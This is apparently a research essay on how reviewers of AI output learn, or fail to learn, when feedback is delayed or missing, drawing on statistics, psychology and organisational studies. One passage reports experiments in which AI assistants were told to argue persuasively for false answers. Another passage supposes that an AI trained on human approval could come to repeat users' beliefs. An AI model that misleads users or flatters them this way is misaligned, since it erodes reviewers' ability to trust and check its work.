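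D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes working on this kind of evaluation for a small-loans company that wanted to use machine learning. The company could look up whether a borrower defaulted when an officer had approved a loan that the system would have refused, but not when an officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved, because no loan was made.

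It is still possible to find out whether one way of deciding is better than another. D’Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) about trials that randomly assign cases to people who decide with AI help or without it. In an invented example, each group of loan officers gets 1,000 applicants:

| | Approved | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers without AI | 600 | 540 | 60 |
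| Officers with AI | 650 | 592 | 58 |

The officers with AI made two fewer bad loans, which the bank can see in its records. They also turned away about 52 fewer people who would have repaid. Nobody observed this directly, but the bank can infer it because random assignment gives both groups roughly the same number of applicants who would repay, and the officers with AI lent to about 52 more of them. The bank cannot tell whether either group refused 50 such applicants or 300, so it knows which group did better but not how well either one did.

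The comparison also assumes that whether a borrower repays does not depend on how the officer reached the decision, and that one applicant's loan does not affect another's outcome.

An AI system that makes the decisions alone is harder to evaluate if it has never been used that way. Suppose it would have approved 100 applicants whom the officers refused. Nobody knows how many of them would have repaid, so the system could have made anywhere from 100 fewer mistakes than the officers to 100 more. D'Amour shows that this range grows in proportion to the number of such cases, and that it narrows if researchers combine data from both groups in the trial.

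Stronger assumptions can produce a single answer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains one by assuming that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, missing outcomes resemble observed ones, and that the data include enough of both. The first assumption fails if, for example, a judge based a decision on something about the defendant that nobody recorded.

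### Regret and the price of delay

Online learning, a branch of mathematics, studies whether a learner can improve over a series of decisions. It measures success by regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight.

If 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad and every mistake loses one point, approving everything loses 100 points and rejecting everything loses 900. A reviewer who makes 130 mistakes has a regret of 30, because she loses 30 more points than she would have by approving everything. Her regret will probably keep rising as she makes more decisions. If it grows more slowly than the number of decisions, T, her average loss approaches that of the best fixed strategy or falls below it, but if it grows in proportion to T, her average loss may stay higher.

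Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) showed how delay affects regret in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*. Their results depend most on the largest number of decisions awaiting feedback at any one time, which is about 18,000 for the reviewer with 200 sign-offs a day and a 90-day delay.

The effect of delay depends on whether the work keeps changing. If every output comes from an unchanging source, the truth about an old output is as useful as the truth about a new one. Delay then adds a fixed amount to regret, from the mistakes the learner makes while waiting. If the worse of two strategies loses 0.1 points more per output, a backlog of 18,000 outputs adds at most about 1,800 points, however long the learner continues.

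If the outputs can change in any way, delay multiplies regret, because a correction may arrive after new mistakes have replaced the one it concerns. Joulani and colleagues deal with this by running many copies of a learning algorithm. Each copy makes one decision and waits for the answer before making another, so no copy has to decide while its last answer is outstanding. With 18,000 answers outstanding, this takes 18,001 copies, and each learns from only a tiny share of the outputs. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of outputs, the guaranteed limit on regret becomes about 134 times larger, the square root of 18,001. Guaranteeing the same average regret then takes about 18,000 times as many outputs.

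Review of AI output probably falls somewhere between these two cases. A developer may replace a model every few months, so corrections about the old model arrive while the reviewer is checking the new one. Only some of the old model's mistakes will carry over.

These results are upper limits on the regret of particular algorithms. Joulani and colleagues believe that delay does add to regret in one setting and multiply it in the other, but they could prove that delay must increase regret this much only when the feedback shows how every possible decision would have turned out. The results also require the average delay to be finite. If a fixed share of outcomes never arrives, the backlog keeps growing as the work continues, and the guarantees become useless. The reviewer could still learn from the outcomes that do arrive if they were a random sample, but the previous section gave many reasons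 why they usually aren't.

### Which actions reveal the truth

When outcomes can be missing altogether, how well the reviewer can learn depends on what she can do to uncover them. Partial monitoring, the theory of such problems, describes them with two tables. One gives the loss for every combination of action and outcome, and the other gives the feedback the learner receives. The learner knows both tables but does not see her losses as she goes.

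Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, showed that problems with a finite number of actions and outcomes fall into four classes. In the trivial class, one action is always best, so there is nothing to learn. In the other three, the best possible algorithm's worst-case regret over T rounds grows as √T, T^(2/3) or T. They call these classes easy, hard and hopeless. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, give an example of each that translates easily to review.

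| What reveals whether an output was bad | Example from professional work | Growth of regret | Rough regret after a million outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging it | Biopsy after a recall | √T | 1,000 |
| Only a separate, costly inspection | Audit of a claim | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Nothing | A diagnosis nobody can ever confirm | T | Hundreds of thousands |

**Flagging reveals the truth.** Antos and colleagues describe an orchard that wants to sell its apples, some of which are rotten. Tasting an apple shows whether it is rotten but makes it unsaleable. The orchard loses one point for each rotten apple it sells and each healthy apple it tastes. A reviewer is in the same position if only flagged work gets a proper check.

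This counts as easy because she loses little by tasting when she most needs the information. If almost all apples are healthy, tasting is wasteful, but a few tastes are enough to show that. If about half are rotten, it is hard to tell whether selling or tasting is better, but she then loses hardly any more by tasting than by selling.

However, the reviewer has to flag some work that she believes is good. Suppose she is sure that one kind of output is nearly always right, when 60% of it is bad. She approves all of it, gets no feedback, and never has a reason to change her mind. For every 1,000 such outputs, she loses 600 points by approving the bad ones, whereas she would have lost only 400 by flagging everything. Her regret grows by 200 points per 1,000 outputs for as long as she trusts her judgement, even though the problem is formally classed as easy.

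*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) solves this problem for a program that predicts whether a rule of thumb gives the right answer. The program would otherwise learn the truth only when it predicts that the rule is wrong, so it also checks a random selection of the cases where it predicts that the rule is right. It counts errors separately for each kind of answer because some kinds are much more common than others.

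**Only an inspection reveals the truth.** In the second example, a program sorts email into spam and legitimate messages and can ask the user for the correct answer. It loses one point for asking, the same as for a mistake, and gets no feedback unless it asks. A reviewer who can approve, reject or order an audit faces the same choice if neither approval nor rejection leads to a check.

A rough calculation shows where T^(2/3) comes from. Auditing m random outputs out of T uses up m points and gives the share of bad ones to within about 1/√m. If that is too imprecise to show whether approving or rejecting is better, picking the wrong one loses about 1/√m points per output, or T/√m in total. For a million outputs, 100 audits would use up 100 points but risk losing about 100,000 to avoidable mistakes. With 250,000 audits, the risk falls to about 2,000 points, but the audits use up 250,000. The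 best balance is around 10,000 audits, or T^(2/3), which keeps both losses near 10,000 points.

Less expensive audits can move the problem into the easy class. Suppose false approvals and false rejections cost the same, and an audit costs a tenth as much as either. Suppose also that an audit lets the reviewer make the right decision about the output. If between 10% and 90% of outputs are bad, the best policy is to audit all of them, which also reveals which ones are bad. By the rule that Antos and colleagues prove, regret grows only as √T. The same growth rate holds for any audit that costs less than half as much as a mistake.

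**Nothing reveals the truth.** If neither approving nor rejecting gives any information and the reviewer has no way to inspect, she sees the same thing whether all the outputs are good or all are bad. If she approves at least half of the T outputs, she makes at least T/2 mistakes when they are all bad. If she approves fewer than half, she makes more than T/2 mistakes when they are all good. No strategy can avoid this. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) sums up the classification by how much a learner must sacrifice to get information. A problem is easy if the sacrifice is small, hard if it is large, and hopeless if no sacrifice would yield the information.

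Learning does not require the full truth about each item. Bartók and colleagues describe a seller who sets a price for each customer and sees only whether the customer buys. She never learns the highest price each customer would have paid, but by trying different prices she can estimate which one loses her the least. The problem is therefore hard but not hopeless. A reviewer could likewise learn from a signal that shows which policy works better on average, even if it never shows whether a particular output was right.

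### What the guarantees leave out

The basic theory compares the learner with someone who takes the same action every time. A reviewer could match the better of "approve everything" and "reject everything" without being able to tell good work from bad. *Apple Tasting* (2023) uses a more demanding comparison, the best rule from a set of rules that use each item's features. It counts a set as learnable if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, even though the learner gets feedback after only one of the two possible answers. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a version in which the learner also chooses which item to judge next.

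The classification also assumes that the feedback is what the learner thinks it is. If an auditor misses the same errors as the reviewer, an audit no longer reveals the truth, and the reviewer cannot tell. The outputs must also not depend on her earlier decisions. Bartók and colleagues assume that outputs are either drawn at random from a fixed source or chosen by an opponent before the first decision. Training an AI system on the reviewer's approvals breaks this assumption, because the system's later outputs then depend on what she approved.

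Within these assumptions, a reviewer can eventually recover from delay if the work stays similar enough. Missing outcomes prevent her from learning unless she can take some action that reveals them. Even in a "hopeless" problem, though, some reviewers can do better than others. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018), which completed the classification by including some special cases, notes that regret in such problems can grow faster or more slowly depending on the algorithm. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) mentions a less demanding definition of regret that compares the learner with what is achievable given the feedback. A reviewer who learned her job where outcomes were available might be right 95% of the time on work that nobody can check, but her experience with that work cannot confirm the figure or help her improve on it.

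## What happens to a reviewer's judgement when outcomes never come back?

People who stop finding out whether they were right don't necessarily become less confident. Psychologists have studied this kind of overconfidence for decades, mostly in professionals who make diagnoses or predictions. More recent experiments have tested whether people can tell a good AI adviser from a bad one without seeing the correct answers. So far it seems they often can't, though there are exceptions.

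### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman was known for experiments in which intuition went wrong, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters whose intuition was often excellent. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's quick judgement. The situation must contain cues that reliably predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice to learn them, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

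Some nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and identified the signs they had been using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The nurses learned fairly soon from each blood test whether their hunch was right.

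Even quick feedback doesn't improve judgement if there is no pattern to learn. A stock trader finds out every day whether a share went up, but the price would already reflect any public information that could help predict it.

A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein discuss, found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and grain inspectors, but poor performance among experienced clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. The first group had better feedback, but the outcomes they judged were also more predictable, so the comparison can't show how much feedback mattered by itself.

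Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors were good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein believe that most professionals have such patchy expertise, and that it leads to overconfidence. Someone who gets plenty of feedback on one part of a job may feel equally sure about a part where feedback is rare. A programmer who reviews code can see within minutes whether it runs but may never learn whether it contains a security flaw. Years of being right about whether code runs could make her trust her judgement about security flaws, even if she has missed most of them.

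### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if feedback is accurate, plentiful and clearly linked to the judgement it concerns, and wicked if feedback is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) gives the example of a physician at a New York hospital in the early 20th century who was famous for recognising typhoid before anyone else could. He felt patients' tongues, and the patients he picked out always developed typhoid. He was infecting them himself because he didn't wash his hands in between, so the prompt and consistent feedback he received confirmed a skill he did not have.

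Hogarth and colleagues classify environments by comparing the cases a person learned from with the cases that person now has to judge. If the two sets differ only by chance, the environment is kind, and more experience helps. If they differ systematically, the environment is wicked, and more experience may not help. Systematic differences can arise because the cases have changed, some were never visible, or the person's own actions affected the results.

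Hiring can involve both of the last two problems. In 1978 Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth published a model of how people come to trust their own judgement, based on how often they get positive and negative feedback and how much weight each has. In an invented example, a manager with no skill at choosing employees interviews 100 applicants, 60 of whom would do well in the job. She hires 20, and about 12 of them would do well without help. The company gives every new employee a mentor, which helps another four succeed. She sees 16 of her 20 choices do well and concludes that she is a good judge of people. She never finds out that about 48 of the 80 people she turned away would also have done well.

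If she does the same every year, her confidence will probably grow, because four out of five outcomes support it. She at least finds out about the four who failed, while a reviewer of AI output may not even find out about her own failures.

Missing feedback can also preserve unjustified distrust. A manager who drops a new process after a bad result will never learn whether it would have worked the next time. Hogarth and colleagues call this the "hot stove" effect. A reviewer who rejects all AI-written contracts after one bad experience would likewise never learn whether the later ones were acceptable.

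### Forecasters and doctors

Laboratory studies show that confidence can easily exceed accuracy. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published in 1977. In one, people judged whether each of 12 drawings by children came from Europe or Asia. They got 53% right, barely better than guessing. Across the experiments, people who were right about half the time were 65 to 70% confident.

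A reviewer who spends longer on a file could become surer of her decision without making a better one. In a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, people read a case study in stages, and the gap between their confidence and their accuracy widened as they read. A likely reason, according to Kahneman and Klein, is that people feel confident when information fits together well, even if it is weak or repetitive.

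Weather forecasters are much better calibrated. They state a probability and learn within a day or so whether it rained. They are less successful at predicting hail.

Doctors often have to wait longer for a less definite answer. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009) studied physicians at an outpatient clinic who were treating patients with possible pneumonia. The physicians overestimated the chance that a patient had it, but they recognised which symptoms were better evidence than others and appeared to take proper account of how common the disease was. So they seem to have had some discrimination but poor calibration.

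Forecasters' and doctors' jobs differ in many ways besides feedback, so feedback alone may not explain the difference in their calibration. A doctor who overestimates the risk of pneumonia may be playing safe, because missing a case can be much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. Doctors are also not always badly calibrated. Dawson (1995), in *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments*, found that studies of diagnosis and prognosis had shown both excellent and poor performance. To find out what feedback does, researchers have to give it to some people and withhold it from others doing the same task.

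### An AI adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments with AI advisers. American psychology students first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They got about half right, as they would have by guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant based on GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model, and answered them again. The instructions warned that the adviser might be wrong.

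The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. It argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In all groups it agreed with the student's original answer twice and disagreed twice. The fifth question was one the student had been very unsure about. The assistant always argued for the answer the student hadn't chosen, which was right about half the time. The researchers counted how many students switched to it.

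In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, they never did.

| Students who switched on the final question | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback (123 students) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Without feedback (128 students) | 90% | 88% | 89% |

With feedback, students relied less on the assistant that had always been wrong than on the one that had always been right. Reliance on the half-right assistant fell in between, but the study was too small to separate it clearly from the other two on this measure. Without feedback, the track record made no difference, and students who had just heard four wrong answers in a row were as easy to persuade as those who had heard four right ones.

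The results also suggest that people trust such assistants from the start. Reliance was already high in the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected trust to build up as the assistant proved itself. Feedback mainly reduced reliance when the assistant was wrong. Even then, 61% of students followed an assistant they knew had been wrong four times out of four. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because the students were unsure of their original answers.

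Feedback did not help students tell which particular answers were wrong, either. When an assistant with a perfect record argued for a false answer on the final question, it persuaded 96% of them. Across the feedback experiment, students got 51% of the final questions right before the conversation and 47% after it. They did learn roughly how far to trust the assistant, which is useful if it stays equally reliable.

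### A stricter test

Jones and colleagues ran those two experiments at different times, so different kinds of students could have taken part. In a third experiment, with 420 students, they therefore randomly assigned who got feedback. They also made persuasion harder. The final question was now the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students talked with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint stating its answer.

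| Students who switched to the wrong answer | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

In conversation, students who got feedback were again much more likely to be persuaded by an assistant with a good record, with a gap of 46 points. Among students who got no feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded more people, but the difference could easily be chance. With only 97 students in the two groups without feedback, the experiment might have missed a small benefit from a good record, but it would almost certainly have detected a 46-point one.

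These students had started with the right answer and felt nearly certain of it, so it is worrying that a conversation with an assistant that had been wrong every time persuaded 48% of them to abandon it.

The students resisted false arguments more often than true ones. During the first four conversations, among those who got no feedback, the assistant won 81% of its disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But students who resisted a false argument did not go on to trust the assistant less. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. A reviewer might similarly reject a faulty piece of AI work and then approve the next one as readily as before.

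This resistance also depended on people's confidence. Across all the experiments, the researchers estimated that when people were only 50% confident in their original answer, an AI assistant was about as persuasive when wrong as when right. At 90% confidence, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when right. People usually ask for advice when they are unsure, which is when participants were least able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

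The students' opinions of the assistants were somewhat more accurate than their behaviour. In the second experiment, those who had talked to the always-right assistant said that it made fewer mistakes, even though nobody had told them the answers. But they didn't rely on it any more than the other students relied on theirs. Surveys of whether people trust an AI system may therefore be misleading about how well they use it.

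People who described themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade, but only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about real experts. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were slightly harder to persuade.

### How far the results apply

A fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers. The participants were older and came from the general population (mean age 37), and all of them got feedback. On the final question, the AI persuaded 90% of people if its earlier answers had all been right and 55% if half had been. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45% in the same two conditions, a difference that could be chance. One possible explanation is that the human advisers often didn't understand the answers they had been told to defend, so their explanations were unconvincing even when they were right.

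This shows that people outside a university also adjust their reliance on AI when they get feedback. But Jones and colleagues did not test them without feedback, so the evidence that a track record makes no difference comes entirely from students at one American university. The students had only four short conversations to judge the assistant, all in one sitting, and no financial reward for being right. A professional who works with the same system for a year would have much more evidence to judge it by.

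The assistants were also unusual because the researchers had told them to argue for a given answer as persuasively as possible and allowed them to make false claims. An ordinary assistant that makes an honest mistake might sound less sure, or admit the error when questioned. But a user who gets no feedback from an ordinary assistant would not have the warning signs of an adviser struggling to defend an absurd position. On one question about a sourdough starter, GPT-4.5 gave up its false answer 54% of the time.

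The experiments compared an immediate, authoritative answer with no answer. Most working reviewers get something in between, such as a complaint from a colleague or a result that might have several causes. Jones and colleagues did not test whether this kind of feedback is enough.

### Judging an adviser by whether it agrees

Earlier studies found that people can sometimes learn how good an adviser is without feedback. In one that Jones and colleagues describe, published by Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger in 2000, people guessed the year of historical events, such as the signing of the US constitution, and received advice in the form of a date and a range. They came to rely more on better advisers. An adviser who guesses 1450 for the signing knows little about American history, and one who gives a range from 1100 to 2020 is unsure. People could also compare the advice with whatever they half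 remembered. A choice between two answers offers fewer such clues, and an assistant that can argue its case may be able to explain away an implausible answer.

In a 2021 study by Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung, participants trusted advisers who confidently agreed with them. Agreement can help people identify good advisers even when they never learn the outcomes, because people who are right most of the time will agree more often with a good adviser than with a bad one.

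Suppose a reviewer answers yes-or-no questions and is right a share *a* of the time, while an adviser is right a share *r* of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of questions on which they agree is

a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r) = (1 − a) + (2a − 1) × r

A better adviser agrees with her more often if *a* is above one half and less often if it is below. If *a* is exactly one half, she learns nothing from agreement. The table gives the results for three levels of accuracy.

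| Adviser | Agreement if the reviewer is right 80% of the time | If she is right 50% | If she is right 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time | 56% | 50% | 48% |
| Right 95% of the time | 77% | 50% | 41% |
| Always gives her own answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows that agreement can mislead even a good reviewer. An adviser that repeats her answers is right only as often as she is, but it agrees with her more often than the adviser that is right 95% of the time. Correlated errors, meaning mistakes that reviewer and adviser tend to make on the same items, have a similar but smaller effect. If an AI system learned from human approval to say what people already believe, agreement would make it look better than it is.

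Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this clue by making every assistant agree with the student on exactly half of the first four questions. This makes the comparison cleaner but may understate what people can learn without feedback in subjects they know well. The clue would not have helped these students much anyway. Of the answers they and the other participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. By the formula above, an assistant that was always right would have agreed with 55% of those answers and one that was always wrong with 45%, a difference too small to detect after a few questions.

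In 2021, before conversational assistants became common, Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin studied people with limited feedback on an AI system. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports that they found people fall back on rules of thumb that can make them rely on the system too much or too little. For example, reviewers who judge a system by how often it agrees with them may rely too much on one that repeats their mistakes and too little on one that corrects them.

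### Learning the wrong lesson from a late result

When an outcome does arrive, people still have to work out what caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. Players had five aircraft and up to seven minutes. Every minute, one AI adviser suggested how many aircraft to send to defend their own carrier, and another suggested how many to send to attack the enemy's. The final score appeared after the whole series of decisions.

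Neither adviser was ideal. The defence adviser tended to send aircraft immediately and all together, but players did better when they sent the aircraft later and a few at a time. The timing of the attack mattered less. Yet when a game went badly, players often kept the same defence strategy and attacked later in the next game, against the attack adviser's advice. They rarely made this change after a good game. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of their plan, and so the wrong adviser.

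That conclusion is plausible but rests on thin evidence. The analysis covered 26 people, and the researchers inferred whom the players blamed from what they did next. As Parakh and Feigh acknowledge, players may have delayed the attack to keep more aircraft in reserve for defence. If so, they had correctly seen that their defence was weak but chosen a poor remedy. The study also had no group that got immediate feedback on each decision, and everyone could see a running score. It therefore can't show that the delay caused the mistakes, and the delay was only a few minutes.

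A reviewer who hears about a false approval months later has a harder task, because the output may have passed through several people and AI systems by then. If she changes the wrong part of her routine, her reviews could become slower without becoming more accurate.

### Good decisions with bad results

People also tend to judge a decision by its result, even when the result was partly due to chance. Psychologists call this outcome bias. It can make feedback harmful, because a reviewer may give up a sensible policy after a failure.

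Suppose a reviewer loses five points for approving a bad output and one point for rejecting a good one. She gets 100 outputs that all look equally good to her, and 10 of them are bad. If she approves them all, she loses 50 points, and if she rejects them all, she loses 90. Approving them all is the better choice, but her employer may hear about some of the ten failures. If she rejected them all, nobody would be likely to complain about the 90 good outputs. If the employer treats each failure it hears about as poor judgement, she will learn to reject all such outputs, and the losses will rise from 50 points to 90.

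Luck can also make bad decisions look good. Kahneman and Klein observe that people who succeed by chance are prone to an illusion of skill, and that finance is full of examples.

Hindsight makes an error seem easier to have spotted than it was, while outcome bias can make people condemn a decision that turned out badly even if they accept that nobody could have known better. A record of what the reviewer knew and why she approved the work would help with both, but she would have to write it before the outcome arrived.

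### When the truth does not change people's minds

As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that these assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as certain about each new candidate. He later called this the illusion of validity. The feedback was clear, but it was about the assessments as a whole and did not weaken the impression each candidate made on him.

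Biswas and colleagues studied how people respond to feedback about single answers from an AI system. They reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On each of 30 trials, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was correct. They then moved a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate how likely the AI was to be right in future. They left their estimate unchanged in 67.3% of cases.

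This looks like a failure to learn, but often a small change or none was reasonable. The researchers compared people's estimates with a standard formula for updating beliefs:

new belief = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here *p* is the person's starting estimate, *c* and *f* are the numbers of correct and incorrect AI answers seen since then, and *S* is how many earlier answers the starting estimate is worth. If someone starts at 70% and *S* is 10, one correct answer should raise the estimate to about 73%, and one incorrect answer should lower it to about 64%. After nine answers, another correct one should add only a point or two, and many people wouldn't bother to move a slider for so small a change.

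Overall, people changed their estimates about half as much as the formula recommends. When Biswas and colleagues counted only the times people moved the slider, the changes were about the size it recommends. People were also more likely to move the slider when the result surprised them. An unchanged slider could mean that the person ignored the feedback, rounded to a convenient number, or was tired of answering the same question, and the data can't show which.

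Some participants, however, missed something they could have learned. Those who never moved the slider in any of the 30 trials began each task with estimates about 30 percentage points away from the AI's actual accuracy and ended just as far off. The others began almost equally far off but ended 21 points away, which is still a large error after ten prompt and accurate answers per task.

The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues responded more strongly to feedback, perhaps because it showed that all four answers were wrong, which is a much clearer warning than a mixture of right and wrong answers. The four questions also included the ones the students had felt surest about, where learning the truth probably makes the greatest impression. A reviewer whose AI system is right 97% of the time will seldom get such a clear signal, even if someone checks every answer.

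The form of feedback may matter too. Hogarth and colleagues report that when people could watch a simulation produce one outcome after another, they became quite accurate on probability problems that people usually get wrong. Planted cases, which are test items with known answers hidden among real work, could give reviewers similar practice. But designers can only simulate a process they already understand, and someone must already know the answer to each planted case.

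## How do institutions correct errors, and what fails when errors stay hidden?

An institution can correct a mistake even if the person who made it never hears about it, as long as somebody recognises the mistake. A hospital that discovers that a retired radiologist missed a tumour can change how its current radiologists read scans, and other hospitals can learn from the same case.

### How a known error changes practice

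Suppose an engineer approves a balcony that is too weak, and it collapses during a party. The injured guests can sue the engineering firm, and the damages give it a reason to check designs more carefully. Its insurer may raise the premium, or insist that a second engineer check every design. The licensing board can suspend the engineer. If investigators find that other firms make the same mistake, officials may revise the building code, which changes the work even of engineers whose structures have never collapsed.

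If nobody ever holds a party on the balcony, nobody sues the firm or complains to the licensing board, even though the design is just as weak. The insurer sees a clean record, and the firm may even win more work because its designs use less steel.

Anaesthesia shows how much these channels can reveal once they start. In the 1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to study malpractice claims that insurers had closed. Many of the claims involved patients who had stopped getting enough oxygen without anyone noticing in time. This evidence strengthened the case for devices that measure oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath, which are now standard in operating theatres. But the claims mostly involved patients who had died or suffered lasting injury, because a patient who briefly went without oxygen and recovered had little reason to sue.

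Incident reports can also cover near misses, in which something went wrong but luck prevented harm. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington's Dulles airport after its pilot misunderstood an ambiguous message from air traffic control. Investigators found that another airline had already had a similar near miss but had warned only its own pilots. The United States then set up a national system that collects reports of such events from pilots and controllers and shares the lessons without punishing anyone.

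Nurses can report a near miss only if they recognise it. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, only 33% of respondents recognised near misses correctly. People may also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* describes an experiment in which people rated a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure or a near miss. They tended to treat the near miss as a success. Similarly, if a colleague happens to catch a false approval just before anyone uses the work, a manager could take this as proof that the review process works.

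Even when people notice something odd, the information may not reach anyone who can interpret it. LSE's *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) points out that a problem can stay hidden because the critical data don't exist or because people collect them in the wrong place. For example, staff on one hospital ward may ignore a single strange result from a new device, but they would see a pattern if they compared results with nine other wards.

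### Learning from very few events

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of the research, describes organisations as learning by turning conclusions about the past into routines, such as rules, procedures and shared beliefs. These routines can outlast the people who created them. For example, a surgical checklist may include a step added after an accident that nobody now working at the hospital remembers.

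Organisations may draw the wrong conclusions because they often have little experience to learn from. This problem is worst for rare disasters, because there are few to study and each one starts a dispute about who was responsible. A firm facing a lawsuit has good reason to argue that its procedures were sound, so liability, which encourages firms to be careful, can also make it harder to find out what went wrong.

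*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) discusses two ways organisations can learn more from rare events. They can study each event in greater depth, by collecting more details and more interpretations of it. They can also simulate events they have not experienced. For example, after two planes pass too close to each other on a runway, an airline can work out what would have happened if one had been a few seconds later.

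Neither method guarantees the right answer, as March and colleagues acknowledge. Levitt and March warn that imagined histories introduce their own errors. For example, the airline might wrongly assume that the pilot would have braked in time. Both methods also require an event or near miss that someone has noticed, so neither can be applied to a false approval that remains undetected.

Organisations can learn from one another's experience, but this helps less if that experience all comes from the same source. If ten hospitals copied a protocol from the same consultant, their confidence in it doesn't amount to ten independent judgements. Levitt and March add that part of what an organisation learns from others is likely to be an echo of what it already believed.

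### Superstitious learning

Levitt and March call it superstitious learning when people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misunderstood how their actions led to the results. It is especially likely when results look the same whatever the organisation does. An organisation that seems to succeed at everything becomes committed to whatever it happened to do early on, while one that seems to fail at everything keeps changing its routines in search of one that works.

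An organisation that hears about almost none of its errors cannot judge its oversight by a lack of complaints. Suppose a company starts using AI to draft contracts and has one lawyer approve each draft. After a year without complaints, it concludes that one lawyer is enough. A competitor uses two lawyers, also hears no complaints, and concludes that two are necessary. If flaws in contracts usually take five years to come to light, neither company has learned anything about how many lawyers it needs, even though both policies appear to have worked.

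*Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* tested the idea on mergers between American banks, whose success is hard to judge objectively. When managers believed their earlier acquisitions had been more successful, the next one tended to perform worse. This association was stronger among banks that had made more acquisitions. It was weaker where those acquisitions had been more varied and where managers had written down what they had learned. These correlations fit the theory well, but they don't prove that overconfidence caused the poor results.

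Organisations seem to learn more from known failures than from successes. Research summarised in strategy+business found that organisations improved after failures but did not see similar gains after successes. One explanation in the summary is that people want to fix errors, record why they happened and establish who was responsible. The research also found that organisations learned little from near misses and small failures.

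### Options that never get a second chance

Organisations are also prone to the hot stove effect, a bias in which one bad result can permanently put people off a good option. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) shows that this bias follows from the habit of repeating what has worked. The effect makes organisations look averse to risk and change even if nobody in them dislikes either.

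Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* describes how learners who avoid whatever looks bad correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. Suppose a hospital's usual treatment helps 70% of patients and a new one would help 80%. The hospital tries the new treatment on five patients and drops it if fewer than 70% of them improve. There is a 26% chance that three or fewer improve, in which case the hospital abandons the better treatment and collects no more evidence about it. If the new treatment had looked better than it was, the hospital would have kept using it and eventually noticed the error.

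Denrell and March find that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias. If the hospital tries the new treatment on 20 patients before deciding, the chance of wrongly dropping it falls to about 9%. But if the treatment helps only 60% of patients, the longer trial gives it to 15 more people, and one or two of them do badly when they would otherwise have got better.

All this assumes that an organisation finds out how well an option works by using it. If errors stay hidden, overestimates can last as long as underestimates. Suppose a company tests two AI tools that are each wrong 5% of the time. The first tool's mistakes crash a program at once, while the second's go unnoticed for years. The company will probably drop the first tool and keep the second. If it keeps choosing tools this way, it will end up with those whose errors are hardest to find.

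### Hair under the microscope

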